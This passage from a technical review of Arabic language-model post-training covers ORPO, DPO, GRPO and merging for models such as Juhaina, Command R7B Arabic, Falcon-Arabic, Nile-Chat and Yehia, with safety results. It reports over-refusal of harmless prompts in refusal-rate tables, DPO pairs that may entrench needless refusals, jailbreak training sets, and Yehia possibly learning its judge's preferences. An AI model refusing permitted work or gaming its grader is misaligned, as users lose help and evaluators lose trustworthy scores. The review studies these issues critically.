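The prompt helped both models, and the larger one much more. The team writes that unsafe outputs from the 70-billion-parameter model fell by more than two thirds, which slightly overstates the overall reduction. It is 63 per cent on the published averages, or 65 per cent when the categories are weighted by their approximate number of prompts. The claim understates the effect on regional questions, where the prompt removed more than 90 per cent of unsafe answers.

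The wording of the prompt may explain this. Its English and Arabic versions are not translations of each other. The English version prohibits certain kinds of help, such as instructions for explosives, cyberattacks and fraud, and tells the model to offer a safe alternative when it refuses. The Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural topics, with short, general answers that avoid details and don't mention any parties or points of view. The team doesn't specify which version it used, but the benchmark is in Arabic.

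If it used the Arabic version, that would easily explain the near-perfect regional scores, because an answer can't attack anyone if it doesn't name them. But a student who asks about the causes of a civil war would learn little from a reply that leaves out the parties and their viewpoints. The team did not measure how the prompt affected helpfulness or refusals of harmless questions.

General risks remained more of a problem even with the prompt, with GPT-5 judging 12 per cent of the larger model's answers in that category unsafe, or about 320 of the 2,700. The category includes malicious uses and dangerous information, where brevity and neutrality offer little protection. The model card on Hugging Face warns against relying on the model for medical, legal, financial or safety-critical decisions without human oversight, and these results support that advice.

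## Juhaina, Command R7B Arabic and Falcon-H1-Arabic

ALLaM, Fanar and Jais 2 were all trained with DPO in their preference stage. Elm, a Saudi technology company, instead used ORPO for its 2024 model Juhaina. Cohere used DPO for Command R7B Arabic, but ran it in two stages and averaged several specialised models after each. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, also used DPO for Falcon-H1-Arabic, and designed both SFT and DPO around very long documents.

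### Juhaina's data and the people who labelled it

*CamelEval* (Qian, Alqurishi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Elm built Juhaina, a model with 9.24 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2. The paper doesn't specify whether Elm started from the base version or the chat version. Starting from the chat version would have carried over Google's own preference training.

The team gathered documents by subject from Elm's internal datasets, the open web and foreign-language collections that it translated. Annotators wrote prompts about these documents to exercise skills such as reasoning, editing and role-play, and an automated tool flagged ambiguous prompts for removal. The team then split the prompts between SFT, for which annotators wrote the answers, and preference training, for which the model generated pairs of answers and annotators gave their preferences. After balancing the subjects,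 the team had about 600,000 rows for SFT and 40,000 for preference training.

People probably wrote only some of the 600,000 answers. Elsewhere in the paper, Qian and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of translated, synthetic and human-written material, and writing every answer by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. It is more plausible that people labelled all 40,000 preference rows. If they did, Elm had more human judgments than SDAIA, whose reviewers checked the chosen answers in 25,854 triplets for ALLaM.

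Qian and colleagues write that native Arabic speakers "meticulously collected and validated" the preference data, but they don't give the speakers' number, countries, dialects or rate of agreement. They stress that annotators need practical examples and a walk-through of the task, and warn that poor communication can introduce systematic errors that make the data worthless. They cite the diversity of Arabic dialects as a reason for the preference stage, but they prioritised MSA when collecting data, so the annotators may have seen few answers in dialect.

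### How ORPO works

DPO measures every change against a frozen reference model. ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, needs only the model in training. It compares the odds of the two answers, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. Let $p_c$ be the chosen answer's average token probability (the geometric mean, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage) and $p_r$ the same average for the rejected answer. The loss on one pair is

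$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_c \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_r/(1-p_r)}\right)$$

The term $-\log p_c$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The other term shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise above those of the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Qian and colleagues do not report their $\lambda$; the example below uses 0.1.

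| | $p_c$ | $p_r$ | Odds ratio | SFT term | Preference term, before weighting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.744 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.511 | 0.251 | 0.536 |
| Both fall | 0.40 | 0.16 | 3.5 | 0.916 | 0.251 | 0.941 |

Before training, the odds are 1 for the chosen answer and 0.67 for the rejected one, a ratio of 1.5. In both later cases the ratio is 3.5, so the preference term is the same. DPO has the same limitation. ORPO's SFT term compensates for this by making the total loss higher than it was before training when both probabilities fall, which discourages that outcome.

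### Elm's reasons for choosing ORPO

After pilot studies, Qian and colleagues chose ORPO because it needs no reference model, which saves GPU memory, and because its built-in SFT loss stabilises training.

The memory argument is weak for a company with Elm's resources, though the saving matters much more to someone with a single GPU. A reference copy of Juhaina would need about 18.5 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, and Elm trained on 64 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A team using DPO can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then unload the model.

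The argument about stability is stronger, as the example shows, but the SFT term has a drawback with data like Elm's. The model generated both answers in each pair, so the SFT term trains it to imitate the better one even when both are poor. In ALLaM's data, by contrast, people had checked the chosen answers.

Fanar's developers also tried ORPO and found that it lowered benchmark scores. Their smaller models were close to Juhaina in size, and one of them also came from Gemma 2. Neither team published its scores or ORPO settings, so readers can't tell whether the teams disagree about the method or just tuned it differently.

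### Training only some of the parameters

Elm kept some of the model's weights fixed in both training stages. For SFT it used Llama Pro, a method that inserts new layers into a model and trains only those. Leaving the original layers unchanged should protect the model's existing knowledge. Qian and colleagues report that this added Arabic skills without harming English, compared with standard SFT, but they give no scores for the comparison.

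For ORPO, the team used freeze tuning, which updates a chosen subset of the model's parameters and freezes the rest. In pilot studies, it did better than updating all the parameters and better than LoRA, which trains small matrices added alongside the original weights. The paper does not specify which parameters the team updated, so other developers can't repeat the procedure.

Llama Pro adds layers, so Juhaina should be larger than the Gemma model it came from, but Qian and colleagues list both at 9.24 billion parameters. They may have listed Gemma's size for Juhaina, or removed the extra layers before release.

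The team ran SFT for three epochs with an initial learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, and ORPO for one epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 32. If 32 is the total batch size, the ORPO run had 1,250 updates, but half of the 64 GPUs would normally have been left without an example. If 32 is the batch size per machine, the run had about 156 updates, and if it is per GPU, about 20.

### What Elm tested and released

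CamelEval is also the name of Elm's test, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The test has 805 translated prompts and another 805 that GPT-4 wrote from Arabic source texts and annotators reviewed. Juhaina beat Gemma 2 in 91.4 per cent of comparisons on the translated prompts. On the prompts GPT-4 wrote, Juhaina beat Gemma 2 in 98.5 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-4o did so in 99.7 per cent.

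It would be surprising if a model of this size were really almost level with GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that answer length can bias an LLM judge, but they report neither answer lengths nor human ratings. The GPT-4 prompts cover less culture than the paper suggests. Nearly half concern science, mathematics, technology or medicine, and only two concern history. The team did not test Juhaina without ORPO, so ORPO's contribution is unknown.

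Elm expected the preference stage to improve safety and respect for cultural norms. The paper gives no count of harmful prompts or refusals and describes no moderation filter or safety system prompt. Its only safety-related result is a score of 80.2 per cent on an Arabic translation of ToxiGen, a multiple-choice test about toxic statements. Two other models tuned from Gemma 2 scored 81.3 and 82.5 per cent.

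Elm released Juhaina's weights under the permissive MIT licence, but Google's terms for Gemma 2 restrict some uses and also cover models derived from it, so companies should check both. Qian and colleagues do not announce a release of the SFT or preference data, though Elm's human preference labels would have been especially useful to other developers of Arabic models.

### Cohere's annotation loop

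Cohere released Command R7B Arabic in February 2025. Alnumay, Barbet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Command R7B Arabic* that they started from Command R7B, a multilingual chat model Cohere had already aligned, so that they could concentrate on Arabic business use. The Arabic model therefore inherits preferences from Cohere's earlier training, which the report does not describe.

The team's main concern was instructions with exact constraints, many of which do not survive translation. An instruction to answer in capital letters, for example, makes no sense in Arabic, which has none. The team approached the problem in four steps:

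1. Expert annotators translated the instructions in the English version of IFEval. They added two for Arabic: include a given number of diacritics, the marks that show short vowels and other details of pronunciation, and start sentences with a specific grammatical verb.
2. The team used these instructions as seeds to generate new Arabic prompts, and then generated answers to them.
3. A reward model scored the answers, and a panel of LLM judges rated the quality of the Arabic.
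4. The team filtered the answers by these scores. To make preference pairs, it chose answers with the largest difference in reward.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have rewards of 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5. The team would pair the answer scoring 3.5 with the one scoring 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap of 3.1 means that a judge should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 96 per cent of the time, so the preference label is probably right if the reward model is accurate. But if the reward model is biased, for example towards long answers, pairing the highest and lowest scores will also select the pairs that the bias affects most.

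Alnumay and colleagues call this a "human-in-the-loop" approach, but the human work they describe is translating and extending the seed instructions. Models then generate and score the data. In a general passage, they mention both reward models and human preference as sources of labels, without giving the share of either. They thank 12 annotators by name but don't report their countries, their dialects, the instructions they were given or how often they agreed with one another. They also don't say which annotators translated instructions and which, if any, compared answers.

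### Specialists merged after every stage

For SFT, the team kept a fixed mixture of good data and tested additions one dataset at a time, fine-tuning the model and running a set of benchmarks after each. It kept a dataset if any important skill improved. Otherwise, it refined the prompts, regenerated the data and tried again. The additions included synthetic data and public Arabic sets such as ArMATH, a collection of mathematical word problems.

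This is a systematic way to choose data, and each test was in effect a small ablation. Publishing even a few of the results would have shown other developers which Arabic datasets are worth using. But when a team keeps whatever data raises its benchmark scores, the final scores become less reliable evidence of general ability.

After the tests, the team had several specialised models, including ones for mathematics and instruction following. The team averaged their weights, as QCRI later did for Fanar 2.0, instead of retraining one model on all the data. Cohere merged specialists after SFT and again after each of two preference stages. Averaging five specialists equally would shrink a change found only in the mathematics model to a fifth of its size, but would fully preserve a change shared by all five. The team also tried giving more weight to important skills and to specialists with more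 data, but equal weights worked best. Alnumay and colleagues do not report the number of specialists or the scores of the other mixtures, and they acknowledge that merging makes their work harder to replicate.

Both preference stages used DPO. The first trained on existing, general preference data to make conversation more fluent. The second was on-policy, ran in several rounds, and included mathematics and reasoning problems in Arabic. The team credits this data with keeping performance high across business tasks. The team does not report the number of pairs, the learning rate, $\beta$ or the number of rounds, so a reader could not reproduce the stages.

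### Cohere's measured gains

Because Cohere started from a finished chat model, its before-and-after scores measure the effect of the entire Arabic programme.

| Test | Command R7B | Command R7B Arabic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Arabic | 57.8 | 69.0 | +11.2 |
| TyDiQA, Arabic (finding answers in a passage) | 79.9 | 83.0 | +3.1 |
| FaithEval, Arabic (faithfulness to supplied documents) | 49.9 | 51.6 | +1.7 |
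| ArabicMMLU | 59.7 | 60.9 | +1.2 |
| AlGhafa-Native (mixed Arabic tasks) | 81.5 | 82.2 | +0.7 |
| IFEval, English | 77.1 | 83.3 | +6.2 |
| MATH, English | 29.9 | 19.6 | −10.3 |

The score on Arabic IFEval rose by 11 points, which is more than 60 per cent of the combined gain on the five Arabic tests. The average gain on the other four was 1.7 points. Annotators had translated IFEval's instructions and used them to seed the training data. Alnumay and colleagues present the result as validating their data strategy, but they do not describe any separation between the seeds and the 541 test prompts. Even if no test prompt entered the training data, the model had practised the kinds of constraint that the test checks. It probably became better at following those constraints, but the 11-point gain may overstate its improvement on unfamiliar ones.

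In a broader comparison, GPT-4o judged answers to 500 prompts machine-translated into Arabic. It preferred the Arabic model to the original Command R7B 58.7 per cent of the time. This is a clear but moderate improvement, and the team reports no ratings by Arabic speakers.

Cohere's launch post, *Introducing Command R7B Arabic* (2025), claims "no regression in the core languages" of the original model. The English average supports this, at 31.4 against the original's 31.6, but the MATH score fell by a third. Alnumay and colleagues suggest that it fell because the benchmark's organisers changed the test after a copyright complaint. Alnumay's team could have checked this by running the original model on the changed test.

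The post also says the model handles dialects accurately, but Alnumay and colleagues say their work focuses on MSA and leave dialects to future research. The model card, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r7b-arabic-02-2025* (2025), also describes the model as optimised for MSA.

According to the card, Cohere used preference training for both helpfulness and safety. Neither the card nor the report gives details of safety data, refusals or safety tests, and Cohere did not announce a release of its preference data. The model comes without a default system prompt. The CC-BY-NC licence allows only non-commercial use, and users must follow an acceptable-use policy. A business can try the downloaded weights but would need an arrangement with Cohere to use them commercially.

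### Falcon-Arabic and its claim to native data

TII launched Falcon-Arabic in May 2025. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2025), from November, describes the model in more detail. It is based on Falcon3-7B, which was pretrained without Arabic data. The researchers added 32,768 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on 566 billion tokens, about 222 billion of them Arabic. They avoided machine-translated text to preserve Arab culture and natural language.

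The team used 4.3 million examples for SFT, 55 per cent of them Arabic. In the launch post, TII describes the data as public datasets combined with "internally collected native Arabic instruction data", but in the paper, Boussaha and colleagues describe the in-house set as synthetic. Both could be true if a model generated the examples directly in Arabic, but most readers would take "collected" to mean that people wrote the examples.

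The claim that Falcon-Arabic used only native data may well hold for pretraining, but not for the whole pipeline. One of the public sets, Bactrian-X, consists of machine-translated English instructions and ChatGPT's answers to them in each language.

The post and the paper are also hard to reconcile on the preference stage. TII writes in the post that DPO tunes the model towards outputs that "humans rate as more helpful, safe, and relevant". According to the paper, the team used public preference datasets, including sets it calls argilla and orca, and the one from Tülu 3. GPT-4o labelled Tülu 3's preference data, which is mostly in English. Boussaha and colleagues name no Arabic preference set and no human raters of their own. From what they disclose, Falcon-Arabic's preference training relied largely on AI feedback on English answers.

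| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| Highest learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| β ("KL penalty") | None | 5 |

A $\beta$ of 5 is 50 times the value for ALLaM and Jais 2, and in ordinary DPO it would hardly let the model move from its starting point. The team probably used length-normalised DPO, as Tülu 3 did, also with a $\beta$ of 5. This version divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. For 200-token answers, a $\beta$ of 5 then acts like 0.025 (5/200) in the ordinary loss, which constrains the model fairly weakly. Boussaha and colleagues do not mention normalisation, so anyone who copied their settings into standard DPO software could get a very different result.

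The launch post gives scores for the base and chat models. After post-training, the score on MadinahQA, a test of Arabic language and grammar, rose from 48.8 to 73.0. The score on AraTrust, the only one of the seven tests that covers safety, fell from 85.4 to 82.5. The drop is small and may be partly chance, but it does not support the claim that DPO made the answers safer.

### Falcon-H1-Arabic and long contexts

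TII's blog post *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) announces three successors to Falcon-Arabic, with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. They combine the attention mechanism of ordinary language models with Mamba, a design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The two larger models accept up to 256,000 tokens, or about 200,000 words, compared with 32,000 tokens for Falcon-Arabic.

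A model that accepts a long document does not necessarily use all of it. Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". The team tried to correct this in post-training. The SFT data included selected long examples and structured reasoning tasks, to teach the models to stay coherent and base their answers on relevant passages. DPO then targeted three faults:

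- drifting away from the subject;
- relying too much on the supplied text;
- neglecting information that came earlier.

Throughout, the team checked that training on long texts did not weaken reasoning or factual accuracy. QCRI had run into this problem with Fanar 2.0 and added a stage to fix it.

DPO could in principle correct these faults. For example, the chosen answer could use a clause on page 40 of a contract that the rejected answer ignores. But TII gives no example of a pair and doesn't explain who or what decided that an answer had overused its context. Long pairs take a lot of compute because the model must process the whole document with each answer, so the training examples may have been far shorter than the 256,000 tokens in the announcement.

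In an interview about TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic, chief researcher Hakim Hacid credits the combination of architecture, new data and post-training with making the models more stable over long contexts. The launch post has scores for general Arabic tests, science questions, culture and dialects, but none for long documents. To support the claim, the team would need to report accuracy at several document lengths, with the relevant passage in different places, before and after each stage. The post warns that performance may degrade at extreme lengths but doesn't specify where that begins.

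The table shows how much less TII disclosed about the newer models' post-training.

| Question | Falcon-Arabic, paper and post | Falcon-H1-Arabic, post |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 4.3 million examples, 55% Arabic, some sources named | Types of example only |
| Preference data | Some public collections named, no count | Purpose only |
| Who judged the answers | Not given | Not given |
| Settings | Given for SFT and DPO | Not given |
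| Safety training | Mentioned as an aim of DPO | Not mentioned |

A launch post is usually less detailed than a technical report, so TII may have taken steps that its post doesn't mention. But without the missing counts and sources, a company choosing a model for legal documents can't tell whether the long examples included Arabic contracts or were English texts with Arabic questions attached. TII advises users to add guardrails and not to rely on the models alone for medical, legal or financial decisions, yet it recommends the 34-billion-parameter version for legal analysis and medical summaries.

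Neither launch post states a licence. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* reports that TII releases all Falcon models under its own Falcon licence. The preference collections that the team named for Falcon-Arabic were already public, but it did not name every collection it used or publish the final selection. TII neither names the preference data for Falcon-H1-Arabic nor announces a release of that data.

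## Atlas-Chat, Nile-Chat, Hala and Yehia

Some smaller teams disclosed much more about their data than TII did. They had less to build, though, since each took another developer's model and trained it further. Researchers at MBZUAI made Atlas-Chat for Moroccan Arabic and Nile-Chat for Egyptian Arabic. A group at KAUST made Hala, and the company Navid-AI made Yehia.

Teams that build on a base model have to add refusal training themselves, whereas a chat model has already learned refusals from its first developer, though later training may weaken them.

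| Model | Starting model | Later training | Published safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-Chat (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) | Gemma 2, chat version | SFT | None |
| Nile-Chat (4 and 12 billion) | Gemma 3, base version | Continued pretraining, SFT, DPO | None |
| Hala-9B | Fanar-1-9B, chat version | SFT, then merging | AraTrust only |
| Yehia (7 billion) | ALLaM-7B, chat version | GRPO | AraTrust, run by the Hala team |

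### Atlas-Chat and the Darija data

Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, has about 40 million speakers but no standard spelling and little written text. In *Atlas-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2024) say they therefore skipped continued pretraining and used only SFT, with 458,000 examples.

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, an English SFT collection, translated | 161,259 | 35.2% |
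| Sentiment labelling | 86,212 | 18.8% |
| Translation between Darija, MSA, English and French | 85,662 | 18.7% |
| Continuations of Darija stories | 48,983 | 10.7% |
| Questions on Moroccan Wikipedia pages, written by Claude | 30,555 | 6.7% |
| Conversion between Arabic and Latin script | 16,920 | 3.7% |
| News articles with their headlines as summaries | 16,756 | 3.7% |
| Social media posts with Claude's responses | 11,808 | 2.6% |
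| Questions about the model's identity | 130 | Under 0.1% |

The team removed scientific material, translation tasks and text in other languages from Tülu, then used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate the remaining examples. The mixture includes fewer than half of Tülu's roughly 330,000 examples. The team also prompted Claude to replace anything culturally unacceptable to Moroccans with something more acceptable. This left Claude to decide what Moroccans would object to, and the team doesn't report how often it changed the text. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude reflects Western cultural values.

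For the "safe response" examples, the team took 3,219 offensive comments from Moroccan YouTube channels and had Claude write a safe reply to each. They make up at most 0.7 per cent of the mixture. Each training prompt includes an instruction in Darija to answer politely, so the model practises being polite when a user asks for it. This is useful but different from practising refusal of dangerous requests, such as how to make a weapon. The Tülu 2 components that the team lists do not include a safety set either, so most of Atlas-Chat's refusals probably come from Google's training of Gemma 2.

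Nobody has published a test of whether those refusals survived, and Shang and colleagues report no harmful-request test in Darija or English. They chose the chat version of Gemma 2 because it scored better than the base version after Darija training. They used LoRA because updating all the weights caused "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of skills learned earlier. LoRA may also have preserved Google's safety training, but the forgetting is a good reason to check. The model had no preference stage, which they list among its limitations.

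The exam scores overstate what SFT added. On DarijaMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that Claude translated into Darija, Gemma 2 9B scored 36.0 per cent and Atlas-Chat-9B 58.3. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap shrank from 22 points to 3 (56.4 against 59.3), so most of the apparent gain was in handling the question format. The improvement in writing Darija is more convincing. On held-out sentences from one of the training datasets, the translation score rose from 0.9 to 28.0 BLEU, largely because general models tended to answer in MSA.

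### Nile-Chat's Egyptian mixture

Many of the same researchers then turned to Egyptian Arabic, which has over 100 million speakers. *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) describes an SFT mixture of 1.85 million examples. About a quarter of the training data is Arabizi, Arabic typed in Latin letters. The team combined Egyptian examples from an existing multilingual collection with translation and script-conversion tasks, and used Claude to translate conversations from several English datasets, including Tülu 2 and 3.

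The Tülu sources had about 1.19 million examples before filtering. If each was used once, they can account for at most 64 per cent of the mixture, and the true share is lower because the team again removed science, translation tasks and non-English text. Unlike Tülu 2, Tülu 3 includes three safety sets:

- CoCoNot, with 10,983 examples of requests that a model should not simply carry out;
- WildGuardMix, with 50,000 examples about harmful interactions;
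- WildJailbreak, with 50,000 harmful requests and attempts to get around safety training.

Together they could supply up to 6 per cent of the mixture. This matters more for Nile-Chat than for Atlas-Chat, because Nile-Chat started from the base version of Gemma 3, without Google's chat training, so its refusals must come mainly from translated English data.

For these translations, the team reversed its earlier instruction and told Claude not to omit or soften harmful content. That was sensible, since a model can't learn to resist an attack that the translator has made harmless. The team then removed records in which Claude wrote something other than a translation. If Claude refused most often to translate the most dangerous prompts, this filter would have removed some of the most useful safety examples.

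### Three faults that DPO was meant to fix

Human evaluators found several faults in the SFT model, and the team built preference pairs for three of them.

| Fault | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing legitimate questions | The original answer, for half of the safety examples kept from SFT | The SFT model's own answer |
| Mixing too much English into Arabic | A new answer by Claude in everyday Egyptian | Apparently the original SFT answer |
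| Ignoring the requested length or tone | Claude's answer to one of 1,000 new prompts | A poor answer by the SFT model |

The pairs for the first fault may not have fixed it. They would help if the prompts were harmless questions that the original data answered and the model refused. But the original answer to a harmful request is normally a refusal, so using it as the preferred answer would teach the model to keep refusing. The rejected answer might well be a refusal too. Shang and colleagues don't say how many of the prompts were harmless or whether anyone checked that the rejected answers were worse.

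The mixing of languages probably began with the translation prompt, which instructed Claude to keep personal names, companies, cities and technical terms in English. DPO may therefore have been correcting a habit the model learned from the SFT data. But the prompt for the new answers also included instructions to use slang, idioms and jokes, and not to use MSA or formal expressions. As a result, the pairs reward not only purer Arabic but also a chatty style, which would be unwelcome in a reply about a bereavement.

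The team's example of the third fault is a 400-word script for a user who had asked for 600 words. The team had Claude write better answers, so these pairs share a weakness with Jais 2's. DPO rewards every difference between the two models' answers, not just length.

The team tried learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.5, and both LoRA and full weight updates. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the lower rate, the higher $\beta$ and full updates "consistently performed better" in benchmarks and human tests. This is one of the few direct comparisons of DPO settings for an Arabic model, but Shang and colleagues don't publish the scores for it, scores from before and after DPO, the total number of pairs, or any details of the human evaluators. They write that the pairs for the third fault gave "finer-grained control" over answers, but they publish no evidence for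 this.

The best available comparison for the 12-billion-parameter Nile-Chat is Google's chat version of Gemma 3 12B, which was trained from the same base model. Nile-Chat scored 62.6 per cent on an Egyptian version of MMLU, one point above Gemma. On culturally adapted prompts, Nile-Chat beat an older AceGPT model in 95.6 per cent of comparisons, and Gemma beat the same model in 92.6 per cent. The gap was much larger on short translations, where Nile-Chat scored 32.2 BLEU and Gemma scored 5.2. The comparisons with AceGPT somewhat favour Nile-Chat, because Claude judged them and had also translated much of Nile-Chat's SFT data and written many of the chosen answers in its DPO data.

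The team describes DPO as an alignment stage for "safety and preference adjustment" but reports no tests of harmful requests or unnecessary refusals. It announced the release of its SFT and preference data, so outsiders can inspect the pairs and run those tests. The Jais 2 team later used the Moroccan and Egyptian SFT sets.

### Hala's translate-and-tune procedure

The KAUST researchers wanted a cheap way to produce Arabic SFT data in bulk. According to *Hala Technical Report*, training cost up to $1,000 and translation about $500. They worked in five steps:

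1. They compressed a large translation model from Cohere to 8-bit precision, which roughly doubled its speed, and used it to translate 405,000 English prompt-answer pairs into Arabic.
2. They had a small Qwen model judge about a million existing Arabic-English sentence pairs and kept the 439,592 that it accepted.
3. They trained LFM2-1.2B, a small model from the company Liquid AI, on both sets to make a fast translator.
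4. They used this translator on six more English collections, including Tülu 3, for a total of about 4.5 million SFT examples.
5. They tuned three LFM2 models and Fanar's 9-billion-parameter chat model on the Arabic data, then merged each tuned model with its starting model.

The small translator scored 48.2 BLEU on 500 exam questions, compared with 53.5 for the compressed Cohere model and 16.0 for LFM2 before training. That is impressive for a model of its size, but exam questions are short, and the researchers don't report a similar check on long answers or on a sample of the finished SFT data.

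They merged with spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which treats each model's weights as a vector and follows an arc between them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{start}} + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $t$ sets how far along the arc the merged model lies. The researchers used $t = 0.5$, the midpoint. If the angle were 10 degrees, both coefficients would be 0.502, so the result would be almost an ordinary average.

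The Hala researchers describe no preference stage or dedicated safety stage. One of their sources consists of preference-style pairs, which they used as SFT data. The English part of Tülu 3 probably added translated refusals, as it did for Nile-Chat, though the researchers don't count them. The rest of Hala-9B's safety behaviour comes from Fanar's SFT and DPO. Merging should preserve some of it by moving the weights about halfway back to Fanar's, but the researchers give no scores for the unmerged model, so the effect can't be measured.

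On AraTrust, Hala-9B scored 89.6 per cent and Fanar 88.3, so the translated data did no visible damage. However, AraTrust is multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right answer and still comply with a harmful request in conversation. The researchers didn't test cultural fit either, which would have been worth checking because Fanar's base model scored poorly on it after tuning on translated dialogue. Hala-9B's score on MadinahQA, the grammar test, fell from 73.3 to 70.4, while its average over six Arabic tests rose by only 0.7 points.

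### Yehia and the judge's grades

Navid-AI's model card, *Yehia* (2025), describes the only model covered here whose builders say they trained the released version with GRPO. They started from ALLaM's 7-billion-parameter chat model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the answers using 3C3H, which covers correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The card doesn't detail how the reward was calculated, but Claude's grades evidently served as the reward.

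Suppose the model gives four answers to a prompt and Claude grades them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the grades were 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A barely noticeable preference of Claude's can therefore influence training as much as a clear difference in quality.

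The judge's reliability therefore matters. Hugging Face's *Rethinking LLM Evaluation with 3C3H* (2024) reports that the best of several candidate judges agreed with human grading at a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a close second. The grades clearly reflect quality to some extent, but people would disagree with a good deal of them.

Navid-AI reports that in early March 2025 Yehia was the best Arabic model with up to 25 billion parameters on AraGen, Inception's public leaderboard. Later that month, Inception's *Redefining Arabic AI Evaluation* (2025) announced a new version of the leaderboard. In the December 2024 edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers by 3C3H, according to Hugging Face's *Arabic Leaderboards*. Yehia was therefore ranked using the same measure and judge that were used to train it.

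The ranking could still reflect real improvement, since correct and complete answers are useful whoever grades them. AraGen keeps its questions private for three months, so Yehia is unlikely to have memorised them. But this doesn't prevent a model from learning the judge's preferences. If Claude gives slightly higher grades to answers with a friendly opening, GRPO will teach Yehia to write friendly openings, which will raise its score even on questions it has never seen. AceGPT had a similar problem because GPT-4 both labelled its preference data and judged its results.

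Another possible weakness is factual accuracy. AraGen gives its judge a verified answer to compare with each response. Navid-AI doesn't mention whether Claude had such answers when it scored responses during training. Without them, Claude would rely on its own knowledge of, say, Omani history, and might reward a wrong answer stated confidently.

Navid-AI doesn't report having Arabic speakers or a different judge compare Yehia with ALLaM. Either comparison could have helped show whether Yehia's answers were better or only graded higher. In the Hala team's multiple-choice tests, Yehia averaged 63.9 per cent and ALLaM 63.3, and the two scored the same on ArabicMMLU. These results suggest that GRPO had little effect on the model's knowledge, but they don't measure whether its conversation improved.

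Most of Yehia's safety training comes from ALLaM. GRPO added harmlessness as one of six criteria. Under AraGen's formula, a response with the lowest grade for harmlessness and full marks for everything else would still score 0.83 out of 1. If Navid-AI used the same formula, the penalty for a dangerous but accurate answer could be fairly small, unless Claude also marked it down for helpfulness. The card gives no prompts, number of examples, group size, KL coefficient or safety test.

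Yehia scored 87.5 per cent on AraTrust, slightly above ALLaM's 86.9. Two reasoning models that another developer, JasperV13, apparently built from Yehia scored only 80.8 and 81.9. Both had a higher average than Yehia over the six tests, so the drop isn't visible from the averages alone.

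## What experiments and outside tests show about these stages

AraTrust, the only published safety check on Hala and Yehia, doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or how often it refuses harmless ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), from the American University of Beirut, measures both for ALLaM-7B, Fanar-1-9B and three general-purpose models. It uses AraSafe's 12,077 human-written prompts, of which 10,823 are harmless and 1,254 harmful. The Jais 2 team had only asked models to classify AraSafe's prompts. In this study the models answered them, and a judge model, Qwen3Guard, decided whether each answer was a refusal.

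Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmful ones. A perfect model would score 0 / 100.

| Model | Before new training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | Not measured |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
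| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |

Before any new training, ALLaM refused the most harmful prompts, but it also refused almost one in five harmless ones. Fanar's starting rates may be for the base model and not the assistant, because the model identifier that Zbib and colleagues list lacks the "Instruct" suffix that the Jais 2 team used.

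An answer that isn't a refusal may still be safe. Two annotators read 300 of the responses and found 44 answers to harmful prompts without an effective refusal. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed refusal with other content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 redirected the user to something safe. If the same proportions held for ALLaM, it would have given harmful answers to about 8 per cent of the harmful prompts, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate for any one model.

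### Adding refusals to SFT

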